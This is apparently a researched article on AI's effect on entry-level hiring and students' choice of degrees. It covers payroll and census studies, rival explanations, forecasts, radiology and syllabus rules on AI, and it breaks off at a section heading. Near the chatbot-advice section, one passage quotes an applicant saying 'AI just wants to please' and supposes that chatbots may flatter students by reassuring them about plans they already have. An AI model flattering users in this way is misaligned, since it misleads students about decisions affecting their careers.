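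The gap comes from hiring, since departures from exposed jobs fell at least as much as departures from other jobs. The people most affected are therefore those still looking for a first job. The gap is also widest where people hand whole tasks to AI. Using Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, the economists found that each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automation was associated with about 10 percent lower employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds. Using AI to assist workers had no clear effect on that age group.

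Autor and Thompson predicted that AI would lower entry-level pay in work such as programming but might create more jobs. The payroll data don't fit that so far. Fewer young workers now hold jobs exposed to AI, and their base pay in those jobs has hardly changed relative to other jobs. For a while, pay even grew faster for young software developers than for older ones. But pay may adjust slowly, and base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which are large in many of these jobs.

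Among occupations where more than 70 percent of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell overall, and exposure to AI made little difference. The difference between exposed and other jobs is much clearer where fewer than 30 percent of workers have one. When the economists compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths halves, from 18 to 9 percentage points.

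Something unrelated to AI may be hurting graduate jobs in general, or AI may be the cause because it is good at the kind of written, standardized knowledge that degrees teach. Either way, judging by these figures, a student has little to gain from switching from one graduate occupation to another with a somewhat lower exposure score.

### How far the result extends beyond one payroll company

The ADP clients in the sample are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large annual US Census Bureau survey, for 2022 to 2024. In the survey, young people's employment grew 2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the payroll data for the same years, the gap was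 13 points.

The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey. They differ most on education, health and public administration, where the payroll data show a gap of 7 points but the most exposed young workers in the survey did 25 points better than the least exposed. Recent changes to the survey's population weights inflate the 25-point figure, and using raw counts roughly halves it. A student heading for a bank or a software company should therefore take the 19 percent more seriously than one heading for a school or hospital.

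*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses government records, which cover far more employers than ADP's. It compares combinations of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio. In the fifth of these combinations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The records don't include occupations, so an insurer's drivers count as exposed along with its clerks.

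### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

Tucker finds that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. That is surprisingly early, because only 3.7 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI, according to Employ America, a research group. Employers could have cut hiring in anticipation of AI, but something else might already have been reducing it.

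*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* makes the most detailed case for an earlier cause. Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in each broad occupation were to be claiming unemployment benefits. Workers in AI-exposed occupations are usually 20 to 80 percent less likely to be claiming than others. This advantage grew during the pandemic, then began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. In some quarters from 2023 to 2025 it disappeared.

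The shrinking advantage also tracked interest rates. When the researchers allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to rates, they found no significant additional change after ChatGPT's release. Without that adjustment, they would have found a large effect of AI.

Unemployment claims, however, are a poor measure of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because when a firm stops recruiting graduates, the people it doesn't hire usually can't file a claim. To get around this problem, Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Compared with earlier classes, the classes of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the most exposed jobs, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release. These graduates were also underrepresented in the best-paid jobs, which suggests that the whole market for new graduates weakened.

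In the LinkedIn data, graduates of 2023 and 2024 who entered exposed jobs found work sooner than their classmates, as in earlier years, but their lead had narrowed. They initially seemed to have searched longer than their classmates because the researchers had data for a shorter time on these classes than on older ones. That difference disappeared when the researchers followed every class for the same number of months.

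Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that jobs more and less exposed to AI were diverging before ChatGPT. From 2018–19 to mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. About 13 of those 30 points reversed the pandemic boom, nearly all of them by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level.

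So the aftereffects of the pandemic can explain less than half of the swing. They can't easily explain why the gap kept widening until June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. AI is a better explanation for that later period, when the tools were far more capable and more firms had them. The LinkedIn data on first jobs stop in December 2024, so they can't show whether AI caused the later widening.

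### Interest rates, over-hiring, outsourcing and remote work

Interest rates began their steepest rise in four decades in March 2022. Expensive borrowing makes firms less willing to expand, and cancelling a graduate intake is easier than dismissing staff. Since the payroll study appeared, researchers have disputed how much this matters, and Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) challenged the study's 16 percent finding. Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded by adding a measure of how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, which left the gap at 18 points. But that measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on software companies.

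Technology firms had also hired far more people than usual during the pandemic. Job advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. That year a US tax change also meant that firms with many developers could owe more tax. A company that spent all of its $1 million revenue on developers made no profit, but under the new rule it had to deduct their salaries over five years, so it owed tax on money it had already spent. Frank and colleagues treat the tax change's effect on jobs as a hypothesis because there is no solid estimate of it yet. Over-hiring and the tax change may explain much of the decline in programming jobs, but the payroll gap barely changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, and it is only slightly smaller when they leave out technology firms.

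Outsourcing is hard to see in payroll data because a job that moves abroad disappears from the data. Work that can be done remotely is the easiest to send abroad, but the payroll study finds slower employment growth even for young workers in AI-exposed jobs that must be done on site, such as bank teller and receptionist. Outsourcing therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it could account for some of the decline in office jobs.

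The evidence on remote work is more divided. Researchers at the New York Fed, part of the US central bank, say it explains 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic, according to The Daily Upside. Managers find it harder to train people they rarely see, so they may prefer to hire experienced workers. The rise was small, from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 percent in 2022–2025 for graduates under 29, so remote work would account for about 0.4 points. In the payroll data, accounting for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 to 15 points. The Fed result covers unemployment among all young graduates, while the payroll result covers employment by occupation.

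*Class of 2026*, a report by the Economic Policy Institute think tank, attributes young graduates' trouble finding work to a general lack of hiring. Employers in every industry are hiring less and workers are keeping the jobs they have, which is hardest on people who don't have a job yet. The information sector, often cited as hurt by AI, employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates. A hiring slump could explain why even graduates with skills less exposed to AI are struggling, but it alone wouldn't explain why young workers fell behind mainly in jobs where people use AI for automation.

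### Comparing places that use AI with places that don't

Comparing employers that use AI with those that don't is a better test than comparing exposure scores. Frank and colleagues describe a study that did this, counting firms as AI users if they advertised jobs working on generative AI. Junior employment at those firms began to fall relative to other firms in 2023, although junior employment across the whole data set had already stopped growing in mid-2022.

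Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't identify individual firms in their data, so they compared states. Employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where use is only emerging. States with heavy AI use probably also have many technology companies, so earlier over-hiring by those companies could produce the same pattern.

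Evidence from outside the United States includes Humlum and Vestergaard's 2025 Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Frank and colleagues report that, in a second round of Danish survey and administrative data, nearly everyone in workplaces that support chatbots uses them, with no measurable effect on earnings. Users and non-users had different wages, but the difference predated ChatGPT. A US survey linked to administrative records gave a similar result, with slightly higher wages and no drop in employment or job openings in occupations that use AI more.

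These results conflict less than they seem to with the American payroll study, which also found little change in pay and none in total employment. Studies of average earnings mostly cover people who already have jobs, so they would miss a firm that keeps all its staff but hires six trainees instead of ten.

Data on job advertisements should reveal such a firm, but New York Fed researchers found that advertisements for junior and senior positions in highly exposed occupations declined at similar rates. One possible reason is that employers advertise junior positions and then fill them with older applicants, which would lower the payroll numbers for young workers but not the number of advertisements. Advertisements are also becoming less reliable evidence of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more openings that they have less intention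 of filling.

### Unemployment among recent graduates

If AI had already closed many entry-level jobs, unemployment among new graduates should be unusually high. Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using the US government's monthly household survey. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They compared summers with each other because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year.

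The unemployment rate for recent college graduates was 7.3 percent in summer 2026, compared with 6.3 percent in 2022 and 7.8 percent in 2024, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). Including graduates who want a job but aren't looking made the rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either. Recent graduates also did not fare significantly worse than older graduates or young people without degrees.

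Unemployment can stay flat even when exposed jobs disappear, as long as graduates find other work or go back to college. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed. The New York Fed therefore also tracks underemployment, the share of graduates aged 22 to 27 in jobs that don't usually require a degree. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 42.5 percent, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), while unemployment for that age group fell to 5.2 percent, its lowest level in more than a year. The underemployment rate is high, but the Economic Policy Institute notes that young graduates worked in such jobs at higher rates as late as 2017.

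Mark Skinner of the nonprofit SSTI writes that recent graduates have had a higher unemployment rate than workers overall since October 2018. AI can't explain why this gap began, though it may be one reason it continues.

Students choosing a subject need figures for each major, and those are older and less precise. The New York Fed's latest table, released in February 2026, uses data from 2024. Techstrong IT (2026), a technology news site, reports these figures from it:

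| Major | Median early-career pay | Underemployed | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All majors | $58,000 | 39.4% | 4.2% |
| Computer engineering | $90,000 | 15.8% | 7.8% |
| Computer science | $87,000 | 19.1% | 7.0% |
| Philosophy | $52,000 | 47.1% | 5.1% |

On these figures, a student who switched from computer science to philosophy would be slightly less likely to be unemployed but more than twice as likely to have a job that doesn't need a degree. Typical pay would be $35,000 lower.

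Even the difference in unemployment is doubtful. In *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*, the Economic Innovation Group checked the previous version of the table, which gave computer engineering an unemployment rate of 7.5 percent. The survey includes so few young people with each major that the true rate could have been from 4 to 11 percent for computer engineering and from 2 to 12 percent for physics.

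Unemployment among computing graduates rose from just under 4 percent in 2022 to just under 6 percent in 2023, according to the group, although 90 percent of them still had jobs. Catherine Morris of Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce puts unemployment among early-career computer science graduates at 7.2 percent in 2021–23, up from 4.3 percent in 2013–15. In both cases, much of the increase came before many firms used AI.

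Computing graduates who find work still mostly find it in computing. According to the Economic Innovation Group, the share of employed computing graduates working in computer and mathematical occupations was less than one percentage point lower in 2023 and 2024 than before the pandemic. But the group acknowledges that some graduates may be staying unemployed while they hold out for a programming job. Its data also end in 2024, before AI agents could do much of a junior programmer's work.

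The enrollment decline therefore began while computing graduates were still among the best paid, but Freeman's cobweb model predicts a different order of events. Stories about graduates who can't find jobs may have contributed, since high school students are much more likely to hear one than to see a table of median pay. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes Irene Chang, who studied industrial engineering at Georgia Tech and wanted to be a data analyst. By August 2026 she had sent about 450 applications and had 19 interviews, but no offers.

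### Whether exposed courses still pay off

Frank and colleagues also asked whether studying exposed skills had become a disadvantage. They used 3 million course syllabi to estimate how much each graduate's program overlapped with tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates of more exposed programs found their first jobs sooner, and they earned more if they entered highly exposed occupations.

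The effects are tiny. One standard deviation more exposure in a graduate's courses was associated with a job search about 0.02 standard deviations shorter. The syllabus data end in 2017, so the study assumes that someone who graduated in 2023 took much the same courses. The pay figures are estimates from a commercial model, and students who choose exposed programs may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. Some of the more detailed results disappeared when the researchers grouped graduates by graduating class instead of by the date they started work.

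This evidence is too weak to justify recommending exposed degrees, but it counts against the idea that they had become worthless by 2024. It is also consistent with another result in the same paper, that exposed jobs lost much of their pay advantage. One standard deviation more exposure in a graduate's first job went with pay 0.089 standard deviations higher before December 2022 and 0.027 higher afterwards, a drop of about 70 percent. Graduates with exposed coursework may have been better at the jobs whose pay advantage was shrinking.

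### What employers say they will do

The National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE) regularly asks US employers how many graduates they plan to hire. In its *Hiring Flat for the College Class of 2026*, employers expected to hire 1.6 percent more graduates from that class than from the one before. By April the expected increase was 5.6 percent, according to *Outlook Brightens for College Class of 2026 Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). NACE's *Job Outlook 2026 Spring Update* (2026) reports that 34 percent of employers planned to hire more graduates, 55 percent the same number and 11 percent fewer.

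First-year students can't learn much about 2030 from a forecast that more than tripled within a few months for a class already about to graduate. The survey is also small. Its spring edition had 185 respondents, and about a fifth of eligible NACE members took part, according to the La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Employers Say New Grads Are Largely Prepared for Work* (2026). The University of Florida's *Breaking Down the Data* (2026) describes the outlook for the class of 2027 as again stable but cautious, and notes that employers are putting more weight on skills and experience than on grades.

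Employers can plan to hire more graduates than last year and still end up with fewer young workers. Suppose a firm has 100 workers aged 22 to 25, nobody quits, and 25 of them turn 26 this year. If the firm hired 18 new graduates last year and hires 19 this year, it can report a 5.6 percent increase in graduate hiring. But it will end the year with 94 workers in that age group, which will appear as a decline in the payroll study.

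Employers may also be planning without a realistic idea of what AI can do. In a randomized experiment that Frank and colleagues describe, employers underestimated how much white-collar work AI could automate. Those who saw evidence of its abilities raised their estimates but didn't change their hiring plans. Instead, they expected higher productivity, new kinds of roles and more spending on training. That is encouraging for graduates if employers follow through. But the experiment measured intentions, and firms that planned to train more beginners could drop those plans if a competitor managed without beginners.

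Graduates' chances also depend on how many others are applying. The large computing classes that started before 2025 will keep graduating until about 2028, so competition for junior programming jobs should stay strong for about two more years even if hiring holds steady.

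## The advice given to students and how earlier advice turned out

Hiring data cover the past few years, but students starting a degree now need to know about the job market of 2030 and later, so advisers have to rely on forecasts. They usually tell students to choose a field that looks safe from AI, learn to use AI in whatever field they choose, build broad skills, study one subject in depth, or continue with computing.

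The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours recommends some version of nearly all of these. Its *How not to lose your job to AI* favors skills that are hard for AI, help people put AI to use, produce things customers want far more of, and are hard for other people to learn. The organization isn't a neutral adviser, since it exists to steer people toward work it thinks does the most good, and it now puts particular weight on reducing risks from AI.

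### Fields that look safe

Health care and skilled trades are the usual suggestions for safe fields. 80,000 Hours recommends apprenticeships in growing trades, such as data center construction, because robots lag behind software. It expects health workers to spend less time on diagnosis and paperwork and more on treatment. It also expects their pay to be steady, though it may grow more slowly than before.

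The payroll data partly support this advice. Exposure to AI mattered most for young people in jobs that don't need a degree, so the data support choosing an electrician's apprenticeship over a receptionist's job more strongly than they support choosing one degree over another.

Benjamin Todd, who cofounded 80,000 Hours, thinks most students who could get a good office job shouldn't switch to a trade. In May 2026 he told Qureshi, who hosts the organization's podcast, that a student who could work in consulting should not retrain as a plumber, because the gap in pay is still large. If pay in the office job started at 100 and fell 3 percent a year, while pay in the trade started at 60 and rose 3 percent a year, the trade would pay more after eight or nine years, but the plumber's total earnings would take about 18 years to catch up.

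This comparison assumes that the student gets the office job, when the bigger risk now is not getting it. It also leaves out tuition and the wages an apprentice earns while training. Todd accepts that the case for trades has become stronger for someone who was already undecided about college.

### Using AI and building broad skills

The top practical advice from 80,000 Hours is to learn to use AI to solve real problems, either in a current job or at a young company that builds AI products. It reasons that better AI makes the people who direct it more productive.

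AI skills are not a substitute for knowing a subject. Peter McCrory, the head of economics at Anthropic, found that people who know more about a field succeed more often when they use Claude for it and recover better from its mistakes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*). Basic AI skills also do badly on 80,000 Hours' own test of whether a skill is hard for others to learn. If every accounting graduate can use the same software, that skill won't help any of them stand out.

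The broad skills on the organization's list include communication, management, judgment and getting along with people. The organization is less hopeful about routine writing but still recommends learning to write as a way of thinking.

80,000 Hours favored these skills in its 2025 article mainly for two reasons. The first was that AI did badly at long, messy tasks. Even in software, its strongest area, it could only do tasks of about an hour. Today's agents can handle much longer tasks, so this reason has weakened, as the organization warned it might. The second reason has held up better. Customers and courts often want a person to take responsibility for a decision, however good the software is.

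Broad skills are also hard for new graduates to prove. Philosophy teaches careful reasoning, but nearly half of young philosophy graduates have jobs that don't usually require a degree. People have traditionally learned judgment in the entry-level jobs that are now harder to get. 80,000 Hours suggests skipping those jobs by joining a small, growing organization, running a side project or managing a contractor. The payroll study can't show whether this works, because the firms in it are larger than average.

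### Depth in one subject, and computing

80,000 Hours also recommends developing deep expertise, because AI systems need experts to oversee them. But it warns that the standard for an expert will keep rising, and advises students to take this route only if they can reach the front of a field quickly and stay there. The same article advises caution about long training such as a PhD or medical school.

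These two recommendations conflict in most subjects, since few people become experts without long training. The hiring data don't resolve the conflict. They suggest that employers still value experience, but that doesn't help a beginner get any. The organization is more definite about ordinary degrees. It thinks finishing college is still worth it for most people, and it usually advises against dropping out without an offer of paid work.

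Its advice has changed most on computing. About ten years ago it told people to learn to code and go into data science, and it says demand grew rapidly soon afterwards. It now calls the prospects for these skills much more uncertain. Spending a month or two learning to code may be worth more than before, because AI makes it faster to learn and lets beginners build more, but spending years on it may be worth less.

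Some evidence favors computing, though it isn't specific to beginners. Todd told Qureshi that engineers who review AI-written code are busier and more valuable than ever. Job advertisements for software engineers have risen since May 2025, faster than the average for other jobs, according to a Chinese report on McCrory's work, 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026).

Job prospects will also depend on how many graduates are competing. Students who start computing degrees now will graduate around 2030, after the large classes of the boom years and probably with fewer classmates. Computing is probably a better choice than the enrollment figures suggest for students who like the subject and want to understand how software works. It is a worse choice for anyone who is counting on being paid to write routine code.

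### Forecasts of AI's abilities and forecasts of job losses

In the best-known warning, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). His warning covered fields including technology, finance, law and consulting, but he didn't tell students what to choose instead.

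His outlook has since changed more than once, according to Lichtenberg. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people may expand the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. In June he suggested that lasting job loss might be built into the technology.

McCrory gave a calmer account in July 2026. US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June and had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often give to Claude. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, but he agreed that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had weakened. His forecast covers only 12 months, so it is much more useful to someone graduating in 2027 than to a first-year student. In September, Anthropic published scenarios for three levels of disruption, and Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe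 out one in five white-collar jobs*, reported that a loss of one in five could happen within four years.

Unemployment has so far stayed far below the range Amodei warned of. His warning can't be judged wrong yet, because the five years end in May 2030, about when today's first-year students will graduate. He leads a company that earns more if employers believe AI can do their workers' jobs, although he has proposed a tax on AI companies' revenue to help those who lose out.

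Forecasts of what AI can do have a very different record from forecasts of jobs, though advisers often treat news about AI's abilities as news about jobs. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most people, including himself, had expected AI to improve too slowly. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, were among the furthest off, while AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

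Epoch AI, a research group, looked at an earlier set of forecasts for the end of 2025 and found that most were fairly accurate. The table combines results from both.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2025 (median forecaster) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, end of 2025 (median forecaster) | 60% | 72.6% |
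| Score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, end of 2025 (median forecaster) | 62% | 82% |
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (median AI researcher, December 2024) | About 2054 | 2026 |

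None of the forecasts in the table was clearly too high. The largest errors were in the forecasts covering the longest periods, which matters for advice to students because degrees take years.

AI improved faster than most people expected, but forecasts about jobs were more accurate. Todd writes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and there have been none.

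In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public, asking separately about AI progress and economic growth. The average economist gave a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but most economists expected growth to stay fairly close to recent trends.

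Experts in the survey also considered a future in which AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even then, they expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall only from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, and they attributed about half of that drop, or 10 million jobs, to AI. They disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how quickly it would arrive. When AI beats another forecast, advisers therefore shouldn't raise their estimates of job losses by the same proportion.

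These forecasts cover everyone of working age, so they could all be right even if hiring of new graduates falls sharply. Data on young workers is therefore more useful than the national unemployment rate to a student looking for a first job.

Long-range forecasts can also depend on small differences in assumptions. In an Epoch AI model that 80,000 Hours describes, wages rise about tenfold until 2037 and then collapse once AI can do every task, but if people remain necessary for 1 percent of tasks, wages keep rising indefinitely. No adviser can know which assumption is right, so 80,000 Hours recommends learning skills that will gain value in the next few years and being ready to switch again.

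### The advice to stop training radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people "should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, within five years, or ten at most. According to The New Republic, he added that there were already plenty of radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, points out that Hinton's prediction and his advice need to be judged separately.

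Some students took the advice seriously. The doctor who wrote the New Republic article was in the third year of college in 2016 and knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) surveyed 484 students at 19 British medical schools for *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology*, and 49 percent said AI made them less likely to consider radiology.

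The 49 percent figure probably overstates how many students gave up on radiology, because students who never wanted to be radiologists could also agree. In *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2023 survey of 281 students, three-quarters would not have chosen radiology anyway. Only about 10 percent of all the students said AI would change their choice of specialty, and another 34 percent said it might.

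*Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* covers 101 medical students in São Paulo. Of the 26 who had considered radiology, 11 had dropped it because of AI, which is a large share of a very small group.

Other surveys found smaller effects. *Attitudes and perceptions of Thai medical students regarding artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that about 28 percent of students were less likely to consider radiology, and the review *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* describes a survey in which AI deterred 17 percent of respondents. The surveys' questions and countries differ too much for the figures to show a trend. The review also cites a study in which people who knew little about AI were more likely to fear that it would replace them.

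The fear has persisted beyond the ten years in Hinton's prediction. In *Factors associated with choosing diagnostic radiology as a future specialty*, published in October 2026, 32 percent of Palestinian medical students expected AI to replace radiologists within their lifetime, and 40 percent thought AI alone would reduce the number needed.

The number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10 percent in ten years, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open positions, and about a fifth had been open for more than 60 days.

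Official projections also show growth. The US government expects radiologists' employment to grow by 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025) notes that the American College of Radiology projected steady growth in the radiologist workforce until 2055.

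This is partly because radiologists do much more than read scans. Todd says that reading them takes about a third of their time, and they spend the rest on tasks like talking to patients and colleagues or deciding whether a scan can be trusted. If a radiologist works 30 hours and spends ten of them reading scans, AI that halves the reading time saves five hours. She can then handle about 20 percent more patients, but the hospital still needs her.

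Radiology case loads also rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made scans cheaper and faster to produce, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. An aging population and wider health insurance contributed to the increase. In Europe too, demand for scans is outgrowing the radiology workforce, according to *Counting coins in the dark* (Seng, Breit and colleagues, 2025).

Finally, insurance rules protect the job. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programs, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. It also isn't clear who would be responsible if AI missed a cancer.

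In 2025 Hinton said that he had been talking only about image analysis. Even so, his prediction wasn't enough to justify his advice to stop training radiologists. He would also have needed to show that reading scans was most of the job, that hospitals wouldn't order many more scans, and that insurers would pay for scans read without a doctor. An adviser can check for similar conditions in any occupation.

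Students who turned away from radiology may not have made the shortage of radiologists much worse. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, worries that fears about AI could worsen it, but she also describes radiology training as among the most competitive in American medicine. If hospitals can still fill every training place, other applicants replace the students who turned away, and the number of radiologists stays the same. The main harm is then to the students who gave up a well-paid career they wanted.

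Radiology's survival doesn't guarantee that other jobs are safe, and people often cite it partly because the forecast failed so clearly. 80,000 Hours lists special effects artists, animators and call center workers among those whose employment was already falling sharply in 2025, and AI may have added to older trends. It also describes how cash machines cut the number of tellers per US bank branch from 21 to 13. Banks opened more branches, so the total number of tellers rose until 2008, but it fell once customers could bank online. Employment of radiologists may still be in the early stage of a similar rise and fall.

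Students choosing a career also need forecasts that reach decades ahead. The New Republic's author was in the second year of hospital training eight years after Hinton's remark. A classmate who started a five-year radiology program at the same time would qualify in about 2028, twelve years after the remark, and might work until the 2060s. Even a forecast that stayed right for ten years would have covered none of that career.

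### Frey and Osborne's list of jobs at risk

The most famous list of jobs threatened by automation is in *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford. It estimated that 47 percent of US workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne first worked with a group of AI researchers to judge whether each of 70 occupations could be automated. They then used a statistical model to estimate the risk for 702 occupations from official job descriptions.

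In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated that machines could technically do 47 percent of jobs within "perhaps a decade or two," a period that ends in 2033. They did not estimate how many people would lose their jobs, though the figure became famous as a forecast of job losses. Thirteen years later, nothing like 47 percent of jobs have gone, and unemployment is low.

Frey and Osborne ranked occupations on the assumption that jobs needing social skills or creativity would be hard to automate. 80,000 Hours points out that therapy chatbots are now among the most popular uses of AI, and that language models are good at brainstorming and writing in many styles, though in 2025 they were still weak at coming up with new ideas. Frey and Osborne gave accountants a 94 percent chance of being automatable and application developers about 4 percent. The 2023 exposure ratings put computer and mathematical jobs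 at the top.

A student who used the list in 2013 to choose computing over accounting would probably have done well for about a decade, because demand for software grew. The list was wrong about why computing would be safe. It gave doctors a risk of automation below 1 percent, and that estimate has held up much better than Hinton's 2016 prediction.

Karger and colleagues still describe Frey and Osborne's work as the standard baseline for rating how exposed occupations are to computerization. A student who finds a risk score online should check its date, because scores from before 2022 mostly reflect what people then thought machines would never learn to do.

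### Chatbots as career advisers

Many applicants now ask AI for advice. UCAS, the British admissions service, surveyed more than 4,000 registered students in November 2025 for *The Role of AI in Student Decision Making* (2026). About 43 percent of all respondents, and 48 percent of those who used AI, had used it to explore higher education.

The applicants' most common topics were courses, where to apply, and entry requirements, followed by careers. One applicant asked where to apply "based on everything you know about me". Another wanted to study marine biology by the coast, and ChatGPT produced a table of universities, including some the student hadn't considered.

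Only 10 percent of students who used AI trusted it for important decisions, while 57 percent trusted it to provide helpful information. Among those who used it to explore their options, 8 percent would probably drop a university after a negative response from AI, compared with 48 percent after a bad open day. UCAS has an interest in these results, because it provides the official information that it encourages students to check. Students may not notice how much AI influences them if its answers determine which universities they look at.

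The survey contains little about the quality of the advice. Of the AI users, 73 percent said they had received incorrect information from AI, but this covers every use, including homework, and UCAS didn't test the answers. Nobody can check a claim that accounting will be a safe career in 2035, unlike an entry requirement, which a student can look up on a university's website.

AI models disagreed widely when researchers asked them to rate the same jobs for exposure to AI. People who ask different chatbots whether a degree is safe could therefore easily get conflicting answers.

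A popular chatbot could repeat one mistaken forecast to hundreds of thousands of students, and universities would see a sudden change in demand. Human advisers also make mistakes, but they make different ones, so some of the errors cancel out across a generation of applicants. One applicant in the UCAS research said of AI comments on application essays that "AI just wants to please". If that is also true of career advice, a chatbot may instead reassure students about whatever they already planned, which would at least make their choices less alike than a shared forecast would.

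## What universities have changed in degrees, requirements and courses

Universities have so far responded to AI roughly in order of how long each change takes, starting with the quickest. An instructor can add a paragraph about AI to a course outline in an afternoon, a new degree takes a year or two to get through a university's committees, and a department that hired too many professors may need decades to shrink.

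### Rules about AI in course outlines

Light, who scored course content for its exposure to AI, also collected about 1.1 million syllabi for 400,000 courses. A syllabus lists a course's topics, its rules and how much each piece of work counts toward the grade. The syllabi come from 20 or 25 universities (his paper gives both numbers), most of them in Texas, where state law requires universities to publish them. The sample therefore leans toward large public universities.

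Before ChatGPT's release, fewer than 1 percent of the syllabi contained a policy on AI, and those mostly dealt with things like translation software in language courses. By fall 2025 more than half had one, and most of these policies restricted what students could do. Instructors in the subjects most exposed to AI were the first to write policies, but the others caught up within three years.

Some universities now require a statement on AI in every syllabus. The University of Minnesota has done so since July 2026, although instructors still choose whether to allow or prohibit AI use (University of Minnesota's *Syllabus Requirements Policy changes*). Students seem to read these statements. *From Caution to Adoption*, a study of one university's syllabus policy, cites a survey in which 87 percent of students said they knew when they could use AI. About 41 percent knew from the syllabus, and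 another 35 percent because the instructor had discussed it in class.

The rules have also become more specific. *How Instructors Regulate AI in College* (Chirikov, 2026) used a language model to analyze 31,692 syllabi from 2021 to 2025, all from one large public university in Texas. Light's sample could well include the same university, so the two studies may not be fully independent. According to Times Higher Education's *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026), instructors introduced strict rules after ChatGPT's release and have since relaxed them in every discipline except the arts and humanities. Cheating was the main theme of 63 percent of the course materials in spring 2023 and 49 percent in fall 2025. Over the same period, the share asking students to credit any AI they used rose from 1 to 29 percent.

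Instructors' rules on AI vary widely by task. Of the policies that mention drafting or revising, 79 percent forbid AI for it. The figure is 65 percent for reasoning and problem-solving, 20 percent for coding and 17 percent for proofreading. Many courses in which students write code teach something else, such as statistics, so the low figure for coding doesn't show that programming teachers allow AI. A psychology instructor may not mind if AI wrote the code as long as the student can interpret the result.

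Some university leaders think the remaining bans are a mistake. Lee Roberts, the chancellor of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, complained in TechCrunch's *The great computer science exodus (and where students are going instead)* that some of his professors in effect threaten students with trouble for using AI, which no employer will do to graduates. The comparison is a bit unfair to the professors, because they assign reports to teach students how to write them, while employers need the reports themselves.

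### What counts toward the grade

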